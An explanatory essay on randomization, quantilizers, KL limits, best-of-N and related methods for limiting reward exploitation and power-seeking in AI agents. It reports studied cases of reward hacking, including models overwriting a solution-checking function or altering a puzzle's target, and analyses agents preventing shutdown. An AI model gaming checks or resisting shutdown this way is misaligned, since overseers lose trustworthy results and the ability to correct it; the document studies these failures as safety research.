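Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral wrote the student's part and also served as the agent's base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

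With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing took little more. With 10 nats, the agent managed to stay silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the unoptimized model over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

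In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average KL divergence per token was lower. Designers should therefore limit the divergence over a whole conversation, not per token. The experiment involved only a few training runs. It supports the claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple, un-humanlike behaviour, but the agent's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to how well it earned reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether reward-seeking in general is simple enough for the theorem to matter.

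Their proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible explanation assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, it never gives an action a greater chance than the people it imitates would have of taking it, so a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from those people. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that requests for help become rare over time. But nobody has found a practical way to compute this imitator, so the remedy remains untested.

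### What staying close gives up

Even a perfect copy of a trusted person limits what an agent can achieve. A commenter on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a forum post about the paper, objects that the approach works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another suggests that a model might extrapolate normal behaviour to new situations about as well as it extrapolates reward. The reply is that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps towards it are nothing like the ones they would have taken.

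None of the three measures distinguishes an excellent rare plan from a harmful one, so the problem with very small values of q also applies to KL and chi-squared limits. For example, reliably finding a cure that people would find once in a billion attempts requires a KL divergence of 20.7 nats, and a limit that high would also allow an equally rare exploit.

Penalizing distance from the base policy sacrifices less improvement when good behaviour is already common under that policy. In the insulin task, the best penalized policy improved on the base policy 86% as much as training on the true reward did. In the pandemic task, it improved only 21% as much.

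## Evidence from language models

Language models are convenient for testing limits on optimization because researchers can draw thousands of answers from one base model and check each answer's proxy score against a better measure of quality. Most experiments vary how strongly the proxy influences which answer is chosen. The few that vary randomness alone give little evidence that it prevents exploitation of the proxy.

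### Best-of-N sampling

In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it appears among the N draws. If the base model gives answer y a probability of π₀(y), the chance that it appears at least once is

$$1 - (1 - \pi_0(y))^N \;\leq\; N\,\pi_0(y)$$

Best-of-N sampling makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 1/N has the same cap, which limits the expected hidden harm to N times the base model's.

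The two methods use the cap differently. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes every answer in the top tenth ten times as likely and drops the rest. With best-of-10, the winner falls below percentile u (written as a fraction) only if all ten draws do, which has probability u¹⁰. An answer at percentile u therefore becomes 10u⁹ times as likely, which approaches ten only at the very top, and about 35% of winners come from outside the top tenth. For the same worst-case guarantee, the quantilizer's average answer is at the 95th percentile on the proxy, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

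Best-of-N draws candidates at random and then picks the one with the highest score, so all of its randomness comes from the draw. The table shows best-of-N applied to the three-answer example, where the unoptimized generator gives the exploit, C, 2% of the time.

| N | A | B | C (exploit) | Average proxy score | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
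| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few draws help because they nearly always include A and seldom include C. But 100 draws usually include C, which wins whenever it is drawn.

### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same pattern with trained reward models. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

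As optimization increased, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score under best-of-N closely follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. It peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve with a logarithm in it. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), others have since found the rise and fall in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

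Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores stop tracking quality. The optimizer's curse in its simplest form cannot explain the decline, because with independent, normally distributed errors the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly.

They also varied the weight of a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the base model, so the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. For comparable changes in reward, reinforcement learning also moved the policy much further from the base model, measured by KL divergence, than best-of-N did, so a KL limit chosen for one method can't simply be applied to the other.

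### Selecting less strongly

The ratio cap also explains why large N is risky. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error on the base model's answers. Since selection makes no answer more than N times as likely, the average squared error on the selected answers is at most Nε², and the average error is at most ε√N. On a scale from 0 to 1 with ε = 0.01, the bound on the average error is 0.1 at N = 100 and 0.9 at N = 8,192. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the loss does grow this way in some cases. If N is too small, however, the draws may not include a good answer.

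Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It gives each answer a weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\max(0,\ \hat r(y) - \lambda)}{\beta}$$

where $\hat r$ is the proxy score and β sets the strength of selection. The program uses N draws to find the threshold λ at which the average weight is 1. It then goes through the draws in turn, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. The result is approximately the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. If scores can't exceed $R_{max}$, no answer should become more than about $(R_{max} - \lambda)/\beta$ times as likely, however many draws the program makes. Extra computing makes the draw more accurate without making the selection any harsher.

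Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers, using four reward models and up to 20,000 stored answers per question. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, relative to drawing one answer. Each cell gives the result for InferenceTimePessimism first, then for best-of-N with N = 8,192.

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
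|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM, 2B | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM, 3B | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N performed worse than no selection on two of the three tasks, and the gentler method avoided most of that loss. With LLAMA-RM, the two methods performed about equally well. The researchers note that many of the differences are not statistically significant. They also used the best β for each case but kept N fixed at 8,192, so some of the advantage may come from tuning only one method.

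Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, hedge by tuning how strongly to select for the proxy score. One of their methods, *soft best-of-n*, draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the proxy score. A parameter λ (unrelated to the threshold above) controls how steeply the probabilities rise. At λ = 0 the method is equivalent to a single draw from the base model, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. Another method, *Best-of-Poisson*, randomizes the number of candidates, setting it to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. Their formula for the resulting distribution implies that no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as under the base model, where μ + 1 is also the average number of candidates.

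They prove that, for a broad class of such methods, the average true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Their program, *HedgeTune*, can therefore find the peak numerically from a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-n, the peak comes where the true reward of the chosen answers no longer correlates with their proxy scores, so selecting slightly more strongly on the proxy doesn't increase the average true reward.

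In their first experiment, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt. The researchers made the proxy correct except in its top few per cent, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. Even when only the top 5% was wrong, the tuned hedge achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. The second experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The researchers trained small proxies on up to 80,000 preference labels, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Tuning kept true reward near its peak in cases where it rose and then fell. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the proxy.

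These results support weaker selection, but they don't show that the randomness itself helps. Suppose that an answer's true value equals its proxy percentile up to the 95th, then falls in a straight line to 0 at the top. Best-of-N peaks at N = 6, with an average true value of 0.72, and falls to 0.19 at N = 100. The best quantilizer, with q of about 0.22, averages 0.78. A rule that always takes the answer at the 95th percentile gets 0.95 with no randomness in its choice of percentile. That rule requires knowing where the proxy goes wrong, but in this example the true scores that HedgeTune needs would reveal that point.

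HedgeTune is also limited as a safeguard because it needs true scores. Designers can get these from a stronger judge or a more expensive reward model, but only for a sample, so an exploit too rare to appear in that sample can't affect the setting HedgeTune chooses.

### Entropy collapse in reasoning models

Developers now train many language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on the code. During this training, models tend to lose most of their randomness. Cui, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), trained eleven models from four families with no KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain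 in performance. Cui and colleagues fit the relation between performance R and entropy H with

$$R = -a\,e^H + b$$

On this account, a model improves by using up its entropy, so its performance stops improving at b − a, when no entropy is left.

Entropy falls because training reinforces what the model already tends to do. If a model gives the right next step 90% of the time and training raises this to 95%, the entropy of that choice falls from 0.33 to 0.20. Reinforcing an unlikely step would raise entropy, but *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports that Cui and colleagues found that the decrease outweighed the increase throughout training with four algorithms. Each update also draws its examples from the already narrower policy, so the losses compound.

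Cui and colleagues counter this loss of entropy with two methods that limit updates on the few tokens that contribute most to it. *Clip-Cov* blocks some of those updates, and *KL-Cov* applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe*, the documentation for an implementation of the methods, lists an average improvement over a standard algorithm of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

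Others use an entropy bonus, with mixed results. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 and finds that the larger one preserved more entropy and led to better test scores. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral reports that the same coefficient let entropy fall on mathematics problems but made it rise out of control on a mix of mathematics and code. Mistral instead loosened the limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the limit on how far an update can lower that probability, for the same purpose. According to *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), researchers still debate whether RLVR needs an entropy bonus.

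Nearly all of this work aims to keep the model exploring new solutions. Researchers judge a method by its accuracy on tests with reliable answers, which can't show whether entropy protects against an unreliable reward. Even for accuracy, more entropy is not always better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with one method solved 71% of a set of mathematics problems, although its entropy had dropped almost to zero early in training. A model of the same size trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps, as its answers grew until they hit the length limit. There is some evidence that entropy has a benefit other than exploration. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to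 whether they are right.

### Varying the randomness and counting exploits

A direct test would keep the model, the flawed reward and the training method fixed, change only the entropy bonus, and count how often the model used a known exploit. There seems to be no published test of this kind for language models.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) provides the closest evidence. To study overoptimization, it trains models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters on a reward model's scores plus an entropy bonus, using several coefficients, and compares them with KL-penalized training under the same settings. As the title suggests, the results were unfavourable to the entropy bonus. One difficulty is that a model can collect a larger bonus by writing more. With a coefficient of 0.01 and one nat of entropy per token, 500 extra tokens earn 5 points of reward whether or not they improve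 the answer. The agent with ten idle actions had the same incentive to keep going.

More is known about *sampling temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is during use. At temperature 0 the model always writes its most likely next token, and at temperature 1 it draws from its own probabilities. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measures hacking in models that solve arithmetic puzzles and have access to the file that checks their solutions. One model, which had learned from examples before reinforcement learning, overwrote the checking function so that it accepted anything. It hacked 96.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1. A smaller model, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, hacked at a peak rate of about 60%, and temperature made little difference. Drawing from a model's own probabilities mostly reproduces an exploit once training has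 made it the normal response.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies models that are rewarded for signs of their own confidence instead of for correct code. Raising the temperature during training did not prevent performance from deteriorating, which happened at 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. With a reward based on token entropy, adding a KL penalty led to very short answers instead of answers of maximum length, but did not improve final accuracy.

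Some evidence suggests that more randomness helps. *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) trains a speech generator to produce higher-reward outputs with higher probability, and a temperature sets how strongly it prefers them. A stronger preference made the generator more likely to exploit the reward by cutting its speech short. The researchers therefore began with a weak preference and strengthened it gradually. They also changed the learning rate schedule, so the drop in reward hacking can't be attributed to the temperature alone.

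When a checker only accepts or rejects answers, the best KL-penalized policy in theory multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor. If the base model gives a correct answer 40% of the time, an exploit that the checker accepts 10% of the time, and a rejected answer otherwise, exploits make up a fifth of accepted answers at any penalty weight. With a very weak penalty, the model is correct about 80% of the time and uses the exploit about 20% of the time. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from this known result. Best-of-N with random tie-breaking also keeps the proportion at a fifth. An entropy bonus without a base model makes every accepted text equally likely, so if the exploit can be written in nine times as many ways as the correct answer, its share is 90%.

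Actual training can differ greatly from the prediction. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a faulty checker accepted 69.5% of a model's answers at first and 99.4% after training on only 320 responses, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs changed in the same direction.

Li and colleagues trace one cause of such departures with a tiny network that learns 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and before reinforcement learning these wrong answers made up 12.8% of the answers it accepted. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut their share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16.0% on average, with single runs ranging from 2% to 56%. Because the problems share the network's weights, training on a problem that rejects a wrong answer makes that answer less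 likely on the others, while training on one that accepts it makes it more likely. A higher learning rate raised the share by 60 percentage points when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer. In this small network, how widely an error was shared and how fast the network learned determined whether the exploit spread, with no change in any reward for randomness.

### Different words, same behaviour

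Entropy in a language model is usually an average over tokens, but an exploit is something the whole answer does. A model that always overwrites the checking function can still vary its comments, its variable names and the order of its explanation. If the text determines the behaviour, the entropy of the text splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{behaviour}) + H(\text{text} \mid \text{behaviour})$$

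The second part is the variety of wordings for the same behaviour, which brings back the problem of duplicate actions with a vast number of duplicates. Suppose one model uses an exploit 99% of the time and has 1,000 equally likely ways of writing either the exploit or an honest solution. The entropy of its behaviour is only 0.06, but the entropy of its text is 6.96. Another model chooses evenly between the exploit and an honest solution and always words each the same way, so its text has an entropy of 0.69. A bonus for entropy over text would be ten times as large for the first model, although it exploits the checker about twice as often.

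Several researchers now distinguish between the levels at which entropy can be measured. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes variety of words from variety of meaning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes the average entropy per token, the entropy of the whole response and the entropy of the final answers extracted from it, and adds that none of these alone shows whether the likely responses are correct. For agents that click and type, *ENVS* measures entropy over actions. It draws eight responses in each of 54 situations and groups them by action type and approximate screen position, so two differently worded plans to click the same button count as the same action. With only eight draws, the measured entropy can't exceed 3 bits, and an action the agent takes once in a thousand times will rarely appear.

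A bonus for varied behaviour would stop rewarding paraphrases, but it would still reward varied exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the larger model settled on a single stereotyped hack. The smaller model's outputs were more spread out, but it still exploited the task, by changing the puzzle's target number to match a sum it could already reach.

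## Disastrous actions among the acceptable ones, and screening before the draw

The smaller model in *Countdown-Code* varied its exploits without giving them up. An even draw from the acceptable set can fail in the same way, because it can pick any plan that passes the threshold, including harmful ones. How much this matters depends partly on the size of the harm and how often the agent draws, but most on the proportion of acceptable plans that are harmful, a value the 1,000-plan example assumed.

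### What one draw is worth

In that example, an even draw over 99 sound plans worth 8 each and one exploit worth −L has an expected value of 7.92 − L/100. If doing nothing is worth 0, the draw is better than doing nothing only when L is below 792. A maximizer always takes the exploit, so it does worse than doing nothing for any positive L. Randomizing therefore makes the agent worth running when the possible harm is moderate, but not when it is severe.

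The limit falls quickly as exploits become more common. With k exploits among the 100 plans, it is 8(100 − k)/k, which is 72 for ten exploits and 8 for fifty. If one exploit does 1,000,000 units of harm, the acceptable set would need more than 125,000 sound plans for the draw to beat doing nothing.

### One draw or a hundred

Now suppose the agent has to do the task 100 times. If it draws one plan and keeps it, it has a 1% chance of ever using the exploit. If it makes an independent draw for each task, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

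| Over 100 tasks | One draw, kept | A new draw each time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ever using the exploit | 1% | 63% |
| Largest L worth risking if the first use ends the run | 79,200 | 792 |
| Average total if each use costs 100 and the run continues | 692 | 692 |
| Standard deviation of that total | 1,075 | 107 |
| Tasks lost, on average, to an opponent who learns | about 99 | about 1 |

A single draw is much better than redrawing when harm is irreversible. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of an error in its reward. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. Suppose the first use of the exploit causes a loss of L and ends the run. An agent that keeps one plan earns 800 with 99% probability and loses L otherwise, so it is worth running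 if L is below 79,200. An agent that redraws completes about 63 sound tasks on average and loses L with 63% probability, so it is worth running only if L is below 792.

When errors are recoverable, keeping one plan and redrawing for each task can have the same average result. Suppose that each use of the exploit loses 100, nobody notices, and the agent carries on. Under either method, the agent uses the exploit an average of once in 100 tasks. An agent that keeps its plan has a 1 in 100 chance of losing 10,000 over those tasks, and otherwise earns 800. An agent that redraws would have to use the exploit eight times before its total fell below zero, which almost never happens. Redrawing is therefore better for designers who can absorb small losses but not a long run of them.

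If someone notices the first failure and removes the exploit from the list, the agent that keeps its plan has a 1% chance of losing 100, and the one that redraws has a 63% chance. But redrawing will probably expose the exploit, which helps if other agents will use the same list.

The clearest reason to redraw is an opponent who learns. If the opponent watches each task and can spoil one plan before the next, it will spoil the plan the agent has kept and win every task from the second onwards. Drawing a new plan for each task means the opponent can only guess which one to spoil.

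### When most acceptable plans seek power

These figures all rest on the assumption that only one acceptable plan in 100 is harmful. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli give a reason to doubt this for highly capable agents. They study how an agent's choices change with its objective and find that maximizers and many random rules tend to pick from whichever group of outcomes is larger. The larger group often consists of outcomes that the agent can reach only by seeking power, which they define as staying switched on and keeping its options open.

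Their smallest example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die immediately, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer survives in four of the six possible orders. Another agent chooses with equal probability between the two outcomes with a utility of at least 3. In two of the orders both outcomes are fruit, so this agent certainly survives. In the other four, one is death and the other is a fruit, so it survives half the time. This agent is therefore at least as likely to survive as to die in all six orders.

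The general theorem compares a set of outcomes A with a larger set B that contains n copies of A. Each copy is a subset of B that becomes A when certain outcomes swap places, and these swaps must leave the agent's full range of options unchanged. Across all the ways of reassigning any utility function's values to the outcomes, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to 1.

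This holds for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. Such rules include maximizing, softmax policies, drawing evenly from the options above a threshold, quantilizing with a uniform base distribution, drawing a few options evenly and taking the best, and even minimizing utility.

Having more options in B is not enough without the copies. Suppose that A is one certain outcome, and B consists of two gambles between two other outcomes, one with odds of 70 to 30 and the other with odds of 30 to 70. B contains no copy of A, because relabelling outcomes cannot turn a certain outcome into a gamble. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 in a random order, a maximizer chooses A in four of the six orders, although B has twice as many options.

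Where the conditions do hold, a random draw can select a harmful plan almost every time. Suppose an agent can bring about any of 1,000 outcomes with certainty. It can reach ten of them without preventing people from switching it off, but it must prevent shutdown to reach the other 990. The agent draws evenly from the 100 outcomes with the highest utility. Even if all ten of the safer outcomes are among those 100, the agent prevents shutdown 90% of the time. If utilities are assigned to outcomes at random, it does so 99% of the time on average. With 99 harmful plans among the 100, the draw beats doing nothing only if L is below about 0.08.

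### How far the theorem reaches

A quantilizer whose base distribution reflects what people do can escape this result, because the number of harmful outcomes doesn't affect how often people choose them. But designers can weaken this protection by discarding results that aren't useful. Suppose the chosen policy does nothing useful 98.9% of the time, does something useful and safe 1% of the time, and does something useful by gaining power 0.1% of the time. If the designers rerun it until it does something useful, the run they keep will be one that gains power one time in 11.

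The theorem also concerns choices among outcomes, not individual movements. Turner and Tadepalli liken this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. A player who presses random buttons in Pac-Man soon dies, whereas one who picks a random ending and plays towards it usually has to survive first. For this reason, an agent that randomizes only its individual movements is less worrying, but it is less useful too.

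An agent's ability also affects how easily a change of reward can redirect it. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an early deep-learning agent called DQN explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever it is rewarded for. An algorithm that explores well can reach whichever screen is rewarded, and most of the possible final screens are outside that room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to redirect in this way. They add that their results don't prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over the world, and that the results are no cause for concern if the agent shares human interests.

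In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the earlier theorem about optimal agents from which this work grew. He objects, among other things, that counting states proves too much. In the original argument, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so few reward functions favour it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with 1,000 outcomes, adding 99,000 kinds of sheep-counting would send the agent to Dreamland 99% of the time on average.

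Designers have an easy safeguard if real agents would behave this way. But real agents might instead treat all sheep-counting as much the same, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what they will do. Thorstad sympathizes with this second answer, which also fits the corrupt-reward results, where describing the shower in finer detail made the same draw look riskier.

He also objects that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it do something else. Power in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to save whales without disempowering anyone.

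These are good reasons not to read the theorem as a forecast. The 99% in the example depends entirely on treating designers' objectives as random rearrangements of one another, which they are not. But the same criticism applies to the reassuring 1%, which also came from counting plans. Listing trivial variations of the sound plans separately would make the exploit look arbitrarily rare. Neither count can replace examining what the plans would do.

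### Goals that many plans can meet

The SatisfIA project, whose members include Jobst Heitzig, Simon Dima, Simon Fischer and Joss Oliver, tries to build such screening into the agent. The designers state the goal as an aspiration, so that many plans satisfy it. The agent screens those plans using explicit safety criteria before choosing randomly among those that pass, because the criteria may be wrong too.

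An aspiration leaves the agent much more choice than an instruction to maximize. If each policy is a point in a space with many dimensions, usually only one point, or very few, maximizes a given quantity. The policies that hit an exact target on average form a surface with one dimension fewer than the whole space, and those whose average falls within a target range fill a solid region. The range also limits the agent from above. An agent with an aspiration of ten to twelve apples must keep its average at twelve or below, whereas a satisficer that must collect at least ten could still collect as many as possible.

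An agent can meet an average target through disastrous actions. Suppose it has to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level. It could calculate how much warming and cooling it can cause, then choose at random between a runaway greenhouse effect and an ice age, with probabilities that make the expected temperature equal the target. To avoid this, the agent needs a way to hit the target with moderate actions.

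### Mixing an under-achieving and an over-achieving action

The project's basic algorithm starts by calculating the lowest and highest expected total that the agent could still get after each available action. For each action it then sets an *action-aspiration*, which is the point in this range closest to the overall target E. The agent picks one action whose aspiration E₋ is no higher than the target and another whose aspiration E₊ is no lower. It takes the second action with probability

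$$p = \frac{E - E_-}{E_+ - E_-}$$

and the first action otherwise, which makes the average come out at E. After seeing what happens, it adjusts the target for the remaining steps and repeats the process.

In one of the project's examples, an agent wants 2.5 apples on average from a market that sells packs of three. If it walks, it is certain to arrive in time and can buy one or two packs, so its expected total is between 3 and 6 apples. If it takes the bus, it has a 2/3 chance of arriving in time, so its expected total is between 2 and 4. If it stays at home, it gets none.

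Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. The action-aspirations are 0 and 3, so it walks with probability 5/6 and then buys one pack. If it considers the bus instead, it doesn't need to choose randomly at this stage, because its target of 2.5 lies within the bus's range. The agent takes the bus, and if it arrives in time, it raises its target to 3.75 to make up for the days when it doesn't. It then buys one pack with probability 75% and two packs otherwise.

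The agent makes this random choice to get the average right, and the target determines the probabilities. The choice doesn't protect against misspecification. That protection comes earlier, when the agent decides which two actions to mix.

Dima and colleagues extend the method to several measurements at once, such as the numbers of apples and oranges and the total cost. With d measurements, the agent freely picks one candidate from all available actions, plus d + 1 others that can pull the averages back in different directions. It then gives the free candidate the highest probability that still keeps the averages within the acceptable range. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets any initially achievable aspiration, provided it knows how its actions change the world and no situation can occur twice.

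The measurements can also record whether particular events happen. For example, designers could require a good event to have a probability of at least 95% and a bad one at most 1%. This limits disasters directly, but only those the designers have thought of and the agent's model can predict.

### Criteria for screening

For other disasters, the project relies on general signs of danger. One is *disordering potential*, the greatest entropy that the agent could give to the future course of events. An agent that scores high could throw its surroundings into disorder through a fault or a change of aim. The calculation is the one a maximum-entropy agent uses to plan for future entropy, with an added term for how unpredictable the surroundings are. But SatisfIA counts this potential against an action instead of in its favour.

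Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, perhaps one learned by observing people. The project's list could also include Turner's *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. A robot that spills paint, for instance, becomes less able to achieve any goal that requires a clean floor. Turner reports that this penalty produced cautious and effective behaviour in simulations even when the other goals were randomly generated. The randomness in this method affects which abilities the agent protects, not which action it takes.

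Simple criteria meant to prevent extreme actions can cause them. Suppose an agent has seven days to bring home 14 apples, and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A moderate plan would be to harvest two a day. The project tested a criterion that kept the agent's target near the middle of what it could still achieve. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third, and then rested. A second criterion penalized large daily harvests. The agent harvested nothing for four days and two apples on the fifth, then had to harvest six on each of the last two. With the two criteria added together, the agent still harvested six on the first day. The criteria failed because the agent applied them one step at a time, without anticipating what later steps would require.

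A safety criterion is therefore another proxy, and an agent that minimizes it can exploit its errors. Dima and colleagues recommend using any such criterion to influence a random choice, rather than letting it completely determine the action.

### Filtering, then softmin

Each criterion gives an action a *loss*, and a higher loss means more danger. If the losses are added together, a very good result on one criterion can offset a very bad result on another. *Filtering* avoids this by applying the criteria one after another. For example, the agent might keep only the actions whose loss on the first criterion falls in the lowest tenth of the range between the smallest and largest loss. It then applies the second criterion to the remaining actions, and so on.

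For the last criterion, the agent uses a *softmin* rule, which makes an action's probability fall exponentially as its loss L rises:

$$p(a) \propto e^{-\beta L(a)}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\eta}{L_{max} - L_{min}}$$

Dividing by the range of losses means the safest action is always $e^\eta$ times as likely as the most dangerous one, or about 7.4 times as likely when η = 2.

Suppose five plans have losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The table shows the chance that the softmin rule picks each plan, including a case where the last plan's loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1.

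| Loss | η = 2 | η = 2, last loss 1,000,000 | η = 13.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.9% | 24.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.25 | 26.0% | 24.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 24.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.6% | 24.2% | 0.003% |
| 1 (or 1,000,000) | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.0001% |

At η = 2, the agent takes the worst plan 5.8% of the time, which is more often than an even draw took the exploit in the 1,000-plan example. Making the worst plan a million times worse lowers its chance only to 3.3%, because the rule measures every loss against the largest one. The other four plans then have almost equal measured losses, so the agent chooses each of them about equally often.

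The designers could raise η to about 13.8 to bring the worst plan's chance down to one in a million. But the agent would then take the safest-looking plan 97% of the time and have little protection if the criterion were wrong about that plan.

The number of dangerous plans matters too. If one plan has a loss of 0 and 99 others have a loss of 1, an agent with η = 2 picks one of the 99 about 93% of the time. The softmin rule therefore doesn't remove the difficulty that Turner and Tadepalli describe, even when the criterion correctly identifies every dangerous plan.

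Filtering does much better in these cases. When one plan has a loss of 0 and 99 have a loss of 1, it keeps only the safe plan. When a single plan has a loss of 1,000,000, it removes that plan and keeps the other four. In the original case, however, a one-tenth filter keeps only the plan with a loss of 0, which leaves nothing to randomize over.

Because the filter is relative, it always keeps at least one plan, even if every plan is harmful. An agent that should sometimes refuse a task also needs an absolute limit on the loss.

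Real filters will also make mistakes. Suppose ten of the 100 acceptable plans are disasters, and a filter catches nine of them but also rejects 18 of the 90 sound plans. That leaves 72 sound plans and one disaster. An even draw now has a 1.4% chance of picking a disaster, down from 10%, and it beats doing nothing as long as L is below 576. Without the filter, L had to be below 72.

The agent could also skip the draw and take the plan that looks safest. If the remaining disaster passed the screening because the criterion gave it such a low loss that it looks safest, the agent would pick it every time. If the disaster only just passed, the agent would avoid it entirely. Whether to skip the draw depends on where the criterion's errors lie, as did the choice between an even draw and the 50th plan.

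### The argument over plain randomization

Many members of the SatisfIA team share the intuition that randomness tends to make an agent safer. Dima and colleagues call a random choice among adequate actions a useful safety measure in itself, arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is true if harmful actions are rare among the adequate ones, but the intuition is not evidence that they are. The experiments in their paper don't test this, because they measure how much computation the algorithm needs in small, randomly generated environments, not how often an agent does harm.

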